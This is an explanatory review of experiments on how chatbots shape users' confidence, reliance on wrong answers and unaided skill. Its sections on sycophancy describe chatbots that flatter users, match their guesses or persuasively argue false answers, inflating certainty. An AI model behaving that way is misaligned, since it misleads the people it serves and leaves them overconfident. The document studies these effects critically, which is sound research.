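$$\frac{P(N \mid d)}{P(B \mid d)} = \frac{P(d \mid N)}{P(d \mid B)} \times \frac{P(N)}{P(B)}$$

If only numbers up to 20 are allowed, eight sequences fit the narrow rule (N) and 1,000 fit the broad one (B). If the chatbot picks at random from all the sequences that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 has a 1 in 8 chance of coming up under N and a 1 in 1,000 chance under B, so seeing it should multiply the odds in favour of N by 125. But if the chatbot picks a sequence to match the person's guess, 8-10-12 is equally likely under either rule, and the odds shouldn't change. Someone who doesn't realise the chatbot is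 matching their guess will become almost certain of N, though the example gave them no evidence for it.

The table shows how people did with four versions of the chatbot. All the sequences were supposed to fit the true rule, and people rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
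| No instructions (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses, but it raised confidence only slightly. Most of the difference between groups comes from people who saw random sequences and lost confidence when their guesses failed. Their starting confidence can't have been above 100, so their final confidence can't have averaged more than about 43, reasonably close to their success rate of 29.5%. The exact figures are uncertain because this group also had the most dropouts, with 16% giving no final rating.

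As with the students' mistaken beliefs about the code, the main problem was that people stayed confident when they should have become less so. Similarly, someone repairing a leak who suspects a worn washer might ask a chatbot for the signs of one and get an accurate list. The list may make them more confident in that diagnosis without ruling out a damaged valve. Web searches can mislead people in the same way. Batista and Griffiths cite research showing that people often search for what they already believe and get results to match, though their experiment didn't compare web searches with chatbots.

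### Praise or content

Praise may matter less than the information a chatbot selects. Batista and Griffiths also tested a chatbot that was told to praise people's thinking but not which sequences to choose. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, so there is no sign that added praise made the rule harder to find than with the default chatbot.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political issues, such as gun control, with chatbots that either agreed or disagreed with them. Talking to an agreeable chatbot made people more certain of their views. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), some chatbots in the last experiment offered facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed.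 One-sided facts accounted for most of the rise in certainty, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in personal conflicts. In its experiments with 1,604 people, sycophantic advice made users more convinced they were in the right. According to The Decoder, changing the chatbot's style from warm to machine-like significantly affected how much people trusted the AI, but not how they judged their own fault. Making a chatbot sound colder may therefore do little to reduce overconfidence if it still agrees with everything users say.

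Not every experiment finds that sycophancy raises confidence. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic. People's confidence in their opinions rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the versions.

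Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, 3.6% with the ordinary one and 9.7% with the strongly sycophantic one. The gap between the first two fits the idea that agreement stops confidence from falling, but the sycophantic version's rate fits less well because it is higher than the ordinary one's. The overall difference between versions was just short of significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

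The ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on standard tests with two possible answers, which may be why further instructions to agree made little difference. People trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary one (3.7 versus 4.3 out of 5), even though it kept to correct answers much more often when a user pushed back. The researchers measured accuracy and trust on different tasks, so this doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers.

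Sycophantic advice can move people away from their first inclination. Human Progress quotes the abstract of an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions in 30 situations. The chatbot flattered people and favoured whatever they were already leaning towards, but on average its advice made their choices less extreme. A chatbot that mostly agrees may still mention something the person hadn't considered. The abstract doesn't mention confidence.

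### Trust in the answer and belief in oneself

Few of these experiments measured what people thought of their own abilities. The table lists this separately from trust in the AI and confidence in a particular belief or prediction. A dash means the study includes no direct comparison.

| Study | Trust in the AI or its answer | Confidence in one's own belief or prediction | Perceived ability |
|---|---|---|---|
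| Steyvers and colleagues | Higher with long or certain answers | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | – | Moved towards the AI's confidence | – |
| Bo and colleagues | No clear difference | Mistaken beliefs persisted with the sycophantic chatbot | No clear difference |
| Batista and Griffiths | – | Rose slightly with the default chatbot | – |
| Rathje and colleagues | People saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased | Rose with agreeable chatbots | Rose with agreeable chatbots |
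| Naveed and Fain | Lower with the accuracy-first chatbot | No clear difference in average change | – |

Only Rathje and colleagues found that a chatbot's behaviour raised people's opinion of themselves. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people were more inclined to rate themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Moore and Healy distinguish this from overestimating one's result on a task. Someone who feels cleverer than average after a conversation about gun control may or may not also feel more capable of a technical task such as rewiring a lamp.

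*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a largely theoretical paper, proposes that praise first strengthens people's belief that they can succeed at future tasks, and that repeated praise then makes them overconfident. This is plausible, but the students in the experiment by Bo and colleagues didn't report such an effect after 15 minutes with an agreeable chatbot. Testing the effects of repeated praise would take a longer study.

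*Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over five sessions, comparing ordinary chatbots with ones that adapted to the user. Adapting made no significant difference to self-efficacy, people's general belief in their own abilities. A personalised chatbot is not necessarily a flattering one, and a general questionnaire could miss a change in someone's confidence about one particular task. Still, the result is weak evidence against the idea that any chatbot that seems to know and support its users will make them feel more capable.

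Some users notice flattery and dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions, found that many people considered it more irritating than harmful. Complaints about overly agreeable chatbots included bad advice on home maintenance. Only about 0.26% of users worried about an inflated self-image. That figure doesn't measure how common the problem is, because people with an inflated self-image are unlikely to complain about it.

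### Explanations that reveal a disagreement

An AI system's explanations can also help people judge better what they know and when to leave a task to the AI. Koch reports that von Zahn and colleagues (2025) found this effect when explanations let people see how the system's reasoning differed from their own. Koch predicts, but does not test, that explanations that are merely fluent will tend to raise confidence more than calibration, while those that expose a disagreement will improve calibration.

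The experiment by Bo and colleagues offers some support for this. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program, and the less sycophantic chatbot then told them where they were mistaken. Their confidence in those mistaken beliefs fell, and their programs improved. By contrast, the explanations that Steyvers and colleagues used justified the model's answer without addressing the reader's own ideas.

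However, a correction works only if the person accepts it. One student told the less sycophantic chatbot that the program wasn't overfitting (learning its training examples too closely). The chatbot correctly explained that it was, but the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable. A complete novice, by contrast, may have no theory to correct. Someone who has never looked inside a tap can't compare their reasoning with the chatbot's until they have some idea of why the tap leaks.

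### Numbered steps

Chatbots often give practical advice as a numbered list, but none of the experiments described here tested whether the numbering itself affects confidence. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and certainty of explanations for quiz answers, which involve no steps. In Kardas and O'Brien's tablecloth experiment, people who read step-by-step instructions felt more capable than people who had only waited, but nobody read the same instructions written as ordinary paragraphs.

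Numbering the steps in an answer could raise confidence for good or bad reasons. It helps people keep their place and notice when they have skipped something, so they may be more likely to succeed. But a list numbered 1 to 8 can look complete even when a step is missing. A novice may also think the steps are equally easy, because "Remove the cartridge" fills one line whether the job takes ten seconds or, with a seized nut, an hour.

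A fair test of layout would give half the participants instructions in numbered steps and the other half the same wording in paragraphs. Within each group, half would get correct instructions and half would get a version with one important step missing. Everyone would estimate their chance of success before starting and then do the task. If numbering raised estimates and success rates equally when the instructions were correct, the extra confidence would be warranted. If it also raised estimates when a step was missing, without helping people notice or get past the gap, the numbering would be giving them unwarranted confidence.

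## Accepting wrong answers

Length, tone and sycophancy can make an answer more convincing, but a wrong answer does little harm until someone acts on it. A novice who has read a chatbot's instructions for fixing a leaking tap can follow them, reject them, check them against another source, or admit they don't know enough and call a plumber. Researchers call following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that counting how often people agree with an AI system can't distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance.

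How sure the novice should be depends on what is at stake. Suppose success is worth g, failure costs L, and stopping costs nothing. Going ahead then pays off on average only if the chance of success, c, is high enough:

$$c\,g - (1-c)\,L > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad c > \frac{L}{g+L}$$

If a flooded kitchen would cost nine times what a working tap is worth, a novice should be more than 90% sure that the repair will work before trying it. Unwarranted confidence causes harm when it pushes people past this threshold.

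### Film questions that the AI got wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*. Participants could always reply that they didn't know, an option most studies of chatbot users don't offer.

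The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong. The experiments therefore show how people treat a chatbot's errors, but not how often they encounter them. Three better-known models all failed on the question about which car a character drives, but they often got the other questions right.

In the first experiment, 314 people answered either alone or with the option of sending each question to the model. "I don't know" made up 36% of responses without AI and 6% with it. The model had failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using recorded answers instead. "I don't know" then made up 44% of responses without AI and 3% with it.

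The other three experiments added payments for half the participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Study 2 (812 people) also asked for a confidence rating after each question. Study 3 (843 people) dropped the ratings, which might have encouraged guessing, and repeated the payment rule beside every question. Study 4 (853 people) displayed the AI's answer automatically, much as search engines now do. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage of responses without AI and then with it. The percentages for wrong answers were calculated by subtracting the other two columns from 100, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

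| Experiment | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17 → 1 | 28 → 10 | 55 → 89 |
| Study 2, paid | 21 → 2 | 33 → 17 | 46 → 81 |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32 → 2 | 28 → 11 | 41 → 88 |
| Study 3, paid | 41 → 8 | 27 → 16 | 32 → 76 |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35 → 1 | 27 → 7 | 38 → 92 |
| Study 4, paid | 39 → 7 | 27 → 14 | 34 → 79 |

News coverage has combined several of these results. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. All three results are in the paper, but the fall in "I don't know" comes from the repeat of the first experiment, the fall in accuracy from the pooled unpaid groups in the later experiments, and the rise in confidence from the unpaid groups in Study 2, where "I don't know" fell only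 from 17% to 1%. Confidence did roughly double among people who were paid, from 37.7 to 73.5 out of 100. Among the unpaid, it rose to about two and a half times its original level, from 29.6 to 75.9.

Without AI, the unpaid group's confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100, and they got 27.6% of questions right. With AI, their confidence averaged 75.9, and they got 10.0% right. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 2 points to about 66. A confidence rating isn't exactly a probability, but no reasonable interpretation of the scale would eliminate a gap that large.

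Unpaid users seem to have added almost nothing of their own. Two of the 18 recorded answers were acceptable after all (a green turtle and a white football kit), so someone who copied every answer would have scored up to 11%, about the same as these users. Some of them must have accepted wrong answers to questions they would have got right alone.

Payment helped a little. Paid participants asked for the AI's answer less often (4.5 times out of six in Study 3, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants), and their accuracy was 5 to 7 percentage points higher. In Studies 3 and 4, AI users also said "I don't know" more often when paid, but still only 7% or 8% of the time. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know" responses, but found no sign of this.

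By the payment rule, the paid AI users in Study 3 lost about 36 cents each on average, while those without AI lost about 3 cents. They believed the answers too much, but their decision to answer wasn't necessarily reckless. When a win and a loss are the same size, it makes sense for anyone more than 50% sure to answer, and the paid AI users in Study 2 were 73.5% sure on average.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants couldn't have known that the researchers had picked questions to make the AI fail, and someone used to chatbots being right might reasonably have trusted this one. This explains only part of the result, since people did better with the same advice once money was involved. It is also unclear whether chatbots are worse than other sources in this respect, because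 nobody in these experiments got the same wrong answers from a web page or a film guide.

### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 participants seven short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The study's chatbot ran on GPT-4o, and hidden instructions made it give the right answer about half the time and the tempting one otherwise, with a short explanation each time.

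In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, which they did on just over half the problems. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people accept an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out.

The 79.8% probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway, so some of those who followed it would have made the same mistake without help. Accuracy is a better measure of the damage. People got 45.8% of problems right alone, 71.0% when the chatbot's answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The last two figures include problems on which people never opened the chatbot.

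Average confidence was 65.3% among people working alone and 77.0% among those with the chatbot, a difference of nearly 12 points. If the chatbot was right on half the problems, its users got about 51% right overall, about 5 points more than people working alone. Confidence therefore exceeded accuracy by about 26 points with the chatbot and roughly 20 without it. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident than its other users.

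In a test with 485 people, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy but hardly changed how often people followed a chatbot's wrong answers (72%, compared with 75% without the limit). Pay and feedback together had a larger effect. In an experiment with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and found out at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. People who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, while those who did better on a short intelligence test tended to follow fewer.

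### Finding out that the advice was wrong

Shaw and Nave combined pay with feedback, so their experiment can't show whether the pay or the feedback helped. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied feedback separately. They had psychology students discuss five science and logic questions with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and to be as persuasive as possible.

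In their third experiment, the model argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four discussions. On the fifth question, which the students had already answered correctly with about 95% confidence on average, it always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many of the students who discussed the questions with it changed their minds.

| | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
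|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people who had seen four wrong answers in a row were not clearly less likely to accept a fifth, since the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. With feedback, they became much warier of a model that had given them wrong answers. But those who had seen the model get four questions right were the most likely to give up a correct answer.

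Some of the students saw only a one-line message stating the model's answer. Overall, these messages changed 17% of minds and the discussions changed 42%. In another experiment, students followed the model 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. These results suggest a chatbot that argues its case can mislead people more than a bare answer or another person can. But ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to persuade people of a false answer, and none of the students had a manual to check the model's claims against.

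A novice's own work sometimes gives the kind of feedback these students got. If a tap still drips, the novice soon knows that something went wrong, but a badly wired socket may work for years, so the novice may not notice the mistake.

### What a better model changes

A simple formula shows how the same trust can be unwarranted with one chatbot and justified with another. Let r be the share of answers that a person follows, a the AI's accuracy and s the person's accuracy alone. If the person follows right and wrong answers equally often, then

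$$\text{accuracy} = r\,a + (1-r)\,s$$

Suppose a novice follows 80% of answers, would be right 30% of the time alone, and is 80% confident throughout.

| AI's accuracy | Novice's accuracy with the AI | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 34 points |
| 70% | 62% | 18 points |
| 95% | 82% | −2 points |

The novice behaves the same way in every row and is no better at spotting errors in the last row than in the first. The novice goes from very overconfident to slightly underconfident because the AI becomes more accurate. Even with the 50% chatbot, the novice is more accurate than when working alone. The average gain from following advice is r(a − s), so it helps whenever the AI is more accurate than the person.

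Shaw and Nave's results suggest the same. Their participants were 31.5% accurate when the chatbot was wrong and 71.0% accurate when it was right. If it had been right on 95% of the problems and people had used it in the same way, they would have got about 69% right. At 77% confidence, they would have been overconfident by about 8 points, less than half as much as the people working alone. *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Wharton Executive Education's account of the research for managers, accepts that deferring to AI can be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

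The formula makes the simplifying assumption that people follow right and wrong advice equally often. In Shaw and Nave's three experiments, people who rejected a wrong answer went on to give the right one nearly three-quarters of the time, far more often than people working alone. Many of them evidently rejected the advice because they knew better. Complete novices will seldom know enough to do that, so the assumption fits them better than it fits people with some knowledge.

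### Rare errors

A reliable AI system may also lead people to check less. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models someone who accepts the AI's answer unless they catch an error in it. If q is the chance of catching and correcting an error, then in the notation used above

$$\text{accuracy} = a + (1-a)\,q$$

Suppose an AI system is right 85% of the time and its user catches half its errors, so that together they are right 92.5% of the time. If the system improves to 90% but the user relaxes and catches only one error in ten, the joint result drops to 91%. If the system reaches 95%, the result is better than in both earlier cases even if the user checks nothing. A better system can therefore make the joint result worse, but only over a limited range of accuracy. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed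 model, in which the loss occurs when people overrate the system and cut back their own effort too far.

It is partly reasonable for people to relax when the AI is more accurate. If q is one half, checking 100 answers corrects 25 errors when the AI is right half the time, but only two or three when it is right 95% of the time, for the same amount of work. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that employers would have to pay people more and more to stay vigilant as AI errors become rarer.

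People are also more likely to miss things that seldom occur. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people labelling images missed a larger share of targets when the targets were rare. The economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua calls the corresponding problem with AI "falling asleep at the wheel". Harvard D3 describes his field experiment, in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 CVs, some of them with help from AI that was about 75%, 85% or 99% accurate. Those with the weaker systems were less likely to pick the recommended candidate automatically. The recruiters were professionals, though, and a novice who stays alert may still not recognise an error.

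An obvious failure can make people more alert to an AI's later mistakes, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a defect with no outward sign. They fixed 12 of 24 such defects when the task came straight after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a task the agent had done correctly came in between. These numbers are small. People who missed a defect were often highly confident that the work was fine.

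So better models probably reduce average overconfidence while leaving people just as sure of the remaining wrong answers.

### Rejecting right answers

People can avoid over-reliance by ignoring the chatbot, but then they lose its help. In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, people got only 71.0% of the problems right when the chatbot would have given them the correct answer. They didn't consult the chatbot on nearly half of these problems, and most of their errors came from those. They seldom rejected a correct answer once they had seen it.

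Persuading people to accept more advice reduces under-reliance, but they may also accept more wrong answers. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI system that was right in 75% of cases. Some also saw what the system concluded from the photos alone and from the specifications alone. When these two assessments agreed, seeing them made people more likely to accept the system's advice, even though the advice was no more accurate than when the assessments disagreed. When the assessments disagreed, seeing them didn't change people's decisions.

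*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found two kinds of error to be rare among teams answering questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of the chances for the AI to correct them, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. But when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, the rate at which teams were misled rose above 10%. Asking another chatbot is an easy way to check an answer, but it can reinforce a mistake that both chatbots make.

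The formula also shows that as AI improves, people lose fewer right answers to over-reliance and more to under-reliance. They lose a right answer by following wrong advice in r(1 − a)s of cases, and by rejecting right advice in (1 − r)a(1 − s). With a chatbot that is right 50% of the time, the novice who follows 80% of answers and would be right 30% of the time alone loses 12 right answers in 100 to over-reliance and 7 to under-reliance. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the same novice loses about 1 in 100 to over-reliance and about 13 to under-reliance.

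These counts give every mistake equal weight. Rejecting good advice about a tap usually leads to a lost afternoon or an unnecessary plumber's bill, whereas accepting bad advice about which cleaning products are safe to mix could put someone in hospital. It is worth checking the label before mixing them, even if the chatbot is right 95% of the time.

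## What people can do once the chatbot is gone

Even a chatbot that is always right can give people unwarranted confidence if they mistake its ability for their own. Someone who follows a chatbot's step-by-step instructions to replace a tap may believe they could replace the next one alone. Researchers have to test people again without the chatbot to find out whether that belief is right.

Suppose B is the score a person expects without help and U is the score they actually get without it. They overestimate their unaided ability by B − U. Compared with practising in some other way, practising with a chatbot changes this overestimation by

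$$\Delta(B-U) = \Delta B - \Delta U$$

Overestimation can grow because chatbot users expect to perform better than other people, or because they expect to perform no better but have learned less. Many experiments measure only unaided performance (U), so they can show a loss of skill but not whether people overestimate their skill.

### Lower scores without help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first two, one group practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a side panel, and the other group worked alone. The researchers had given the model the solution to every problem, so a user could type "answer?" and get the right one. They then removed the panel without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The third experiment used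 reading comprehension, with five questions for practice and three for the test. Each session took about 15 minutes. The table shows the results for the final three problems.

| Experiment | Right: worked alone throughout | Right: had used AI | Skipped: worked alone throughout | Skipped: had used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
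| Reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably inflated. The researchers excluded people who got fewer than three practice problems right, but chatbot users could get three right by copying the chatbot's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 chatbot users, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the chatbot group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short test before anyone had access to the chatbot. The gap shrank to 6 points, which is still unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.019).

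Part of the difference comes from people giving up on problems. In the second experiment, people who had used AI correctly solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with about 83% for the others. They also skipped slightly more problems, a difference that was not significant in this experiment but was in the other two.

Those who had used the chatbot mainly to get answers did worst, with 65% right, compared with 76% for people who had asked it for hints and 89% for people who said they hadn't used it at all. These scores don't establish that copying does the damage. People who ignored the chatbot had much the same experience as those who never had one, yet scored 12 points higher. They must have been more able or more determined to begin with, even though the short test beforehand didn't detect it. The people who copied may likewise have been weaker from the start.

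Ten minutes is also too short for adults to forget fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder afterwards. A simpler explanation is that the other group was warmed up from having just done a dozen problems by themselves. The researchers tested everyone straight away, so it isn't clear whether the effect would last until the next day.

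Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, found a larger loss among schoolchildren. They randomly assigned nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school to practise mathematics with one of two GPT-4 tutors or with neither. One tutor behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other gave hints without revealing the answer. The students used class sessions to review material they had already covered, according to the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

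KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on the later test (both are relative differences, not percentage points). Students with the hint-giving tutor solved 127% more practice problems but did no better or worse on the test than students who had practised alone. The practice results alone would have suggested that both groups were learning much more than the students without AI.

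Programming is closer to the tasks adults bring to a chatbot. In Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Trio lets a program do several things at once, which takes time to get used to. All the programmers had written instructions and could search the web, and half also had a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

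The chatbot users scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than the people without the chatbot (P = 0.010). That is about 15% of the marks, although Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%. The chatbot users weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes working out what to ask. However, all 26 finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without the chatbot ran out of time on the second.

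This comparison is especially useful because the group without the chatbot had instructions and a search engine, which a novice would otherwise use. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, plausibly because the group without the chatbot had met more errors. Its typical programmer hit three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical chatbot user hit one.

Quiz scores varied widely among the chatbot users. Twelve of them had the chatbot write most of the code or repeatedly asked it to fix or check their work, and their average scores ranged from 24% to 39%, depending on the approach. Another twelve asked about concepts or wanted the code explained, and their averages ranged from 65% to 86%. Two of these twelve let the chatbot write the code first and then questioned it until they understood. These averages are only suggestive, because the programmers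 chose their own approach and each approach had between two and seven users.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping a comparison group from using AI. In two early trials on another recruitment site, roughly a quarter to a third of the people who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. For the final study, the researchers checked screen recordings. Experiments that only ask people not to use AI may include some who did, which makes the scores a less reliable measure of what people can do unaided.

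The losses may also build up outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of interactions with a commercial mathematics platover nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, and concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. It relies on natural differences between problems, such as how easily a student could hand them to a chatbot, so other explanations are harder to rule out than in a randomised trial, including other changes over those years.

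### Whether people notice

Liu and colleagues didn't ask people how well they expected to do. The former chatbot users' extra skipping is a faint hint that they didn't feel unusually capable. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so someone who thought they could solve a problem had little reason to skip it, except to save effort.

Bastani and colleagues did ask, and the students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the test. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes the students who used AI, including the high achievers, as overly optimistic about their learning. For the ordinary chatbot, this was mainly because students' test scores dropped while their opinion of their learning stayed about where it would have been without the chatbot. In the notation above, ΔB was close to zero and ΔU was negative.

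This is still unwarranted confidence, and probably a common kind, but it is a different mistake from feeling newly expert after using a chatbot. It also calls for a different remedy, because these students needed to find out what they had failed to learn.

The programmers who used a chatbot seem to have noticed that they learned less. In a survey after the quiz, they rated their own learning lower than the other group rated theirs, and their quiz scores were lower too. Some wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding, and several wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked.

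This may be because the survey came after a difficult quiz, which showed the programmers what they didn't know. The researchers had also told them beforehand that a quiz would follow, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. Someone who has just finished a repair gets no quiz. The programmers also had at least a year's experience with Python, so they probably had a better idea than a novice would of what it is like to know a library well.

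The clearest report of people feeling they learned more while learning less comes from Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea. Somi Joo, Changjun Lee and Daeho Lee randomly assigned 88 university students to use GPT-4o at different stages of working on high-school-level material, such as reading about a concept, solving problems or checking their answers. Students who used the chatbot to solve problems scored higher on a later test than those who used it only to understand the concept, according to the university's account in Asia Research News, *Uncovering Multidimensional Effects of Generative AI on Learning*.

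Within the problem-solving group, students who usually relied heavily on AI tended to score lower on the test. Yet they felt they had learned more, and they were more satisfied.

In *You Did Not Learn That With AI*, a commentary on the study, Illingworth (2026) concludes that the false confidence comes from the tool. The experiment can't show that, because the researchers controlled when each student used GPT-4o but not how much the student usually depended on AI. Weaker students may depend on AI more because they need more help, and people who like using AI may rate any session with it highly. Either would produce the same pattern without the chatbot changing anyone's opinion of themselves.

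The group was also small, since it was only part of the 88, and "perceived learning" is a rating rather than a predicted score. The result is a good reason to distrust the feeling of having learned something from a chatbot, but it is weak evidence about what causes that feeling.

### Adults who expected too little

In *Designing Against Deskilling* (August 2026), Maier, Schwabe and colleagues had 704 adults in the United Kingdom practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-problem test without AI. One group practised alone, and the other four had an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and the complete answer only if explicitly asked. After practising, everyone predicted how many of the six test problems they would get right. Those with the assistant knew they wouldn't have it for the test.

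Two of the four groups also received a short note after each problem about how they had used the assistant. Two groups, including one that received the notes, earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more of the solution. The predicted scores in the table are calculated from the actual scores and the average errors. Discrimination is again the AUC.

| Group | Right in practice | Predicted test score (of 6) | Actual test score (of 6) | Underestimation | Discrimination |
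|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 68% | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Assistant only | 77% | 3.2 | 3.7 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| With notes | 79% | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| With points | 74% | 2.8 | 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| With both | 78% | 3.3 | 3.8 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

Every group underestimated itself on average. The groups didn't differ significantly in how far off their predictions were (P = 0.219) or in discrimination (P = 0.662).

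People who had only the assistant got 77% of the practice problems right, but they expected to get just over half of the test problems right. If they had taken full credit for their practice results, they would have predicted about 4.6 out of 6, not 3.2. They evidently more than allowed for losing the help, which suggests that people don't simply take the chatbot's work for their own. The people in the study by Fernandes and colleagues did something similar when they estimated their scores with and without ChatGPT separately.

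The assistant may have affected people's self-assessment. All four groups that had it underestimated themselves by less than the group without it. Based on the published averages and spreads, the combined difference is roughly a third of a problem, with a plausible range from almost nothing to about 0.6. The overall test can miss this because it is a test for any difference among all five groups at once. But nobody planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

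If the difference is real, it favors the assistant. People who had used it were slightly more confident relative to their scores, but because everyone started out too pessimistic, this brought their confidence closer to their actual performance.

The averages also don't show how many people were too optimistic. The errors in people's estimates of their own scores had a standard deviation of about 1.6 problems out of six. If those errors followed a bell curve, around a quarter of the people with only the assistant overestimated their score by at least one problem, as did about a fifth of those who practised alone.

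Maier and colleagues also found no clear loss of skill. People with only the assistant got 62% of the test problems right and people without AI got 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The plausible range for the effect runs from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 5, which includes the 6-point loss in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues.

One likely reason for the milder result is that people had to ask for complete answers. Only 39% of those with just the assistant ever did, whereas 61% of the chatbot users in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues said they had used it mainly to get answers. People who asked for complete answers more often did worse on the test, but they had also been less confident before they began. Some of them were probably weaker to start with, as with the people who copied in the earlier experiment.

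People may have been cautious because they saw the correct solution after every practice problem, so they knew which ones they had got wrong, and because they knew a test without help was coming. Someone following a chatbot's instructions at home often has neither advantage. But the experiment didn't vary these conditions, so it can't show which mattered.

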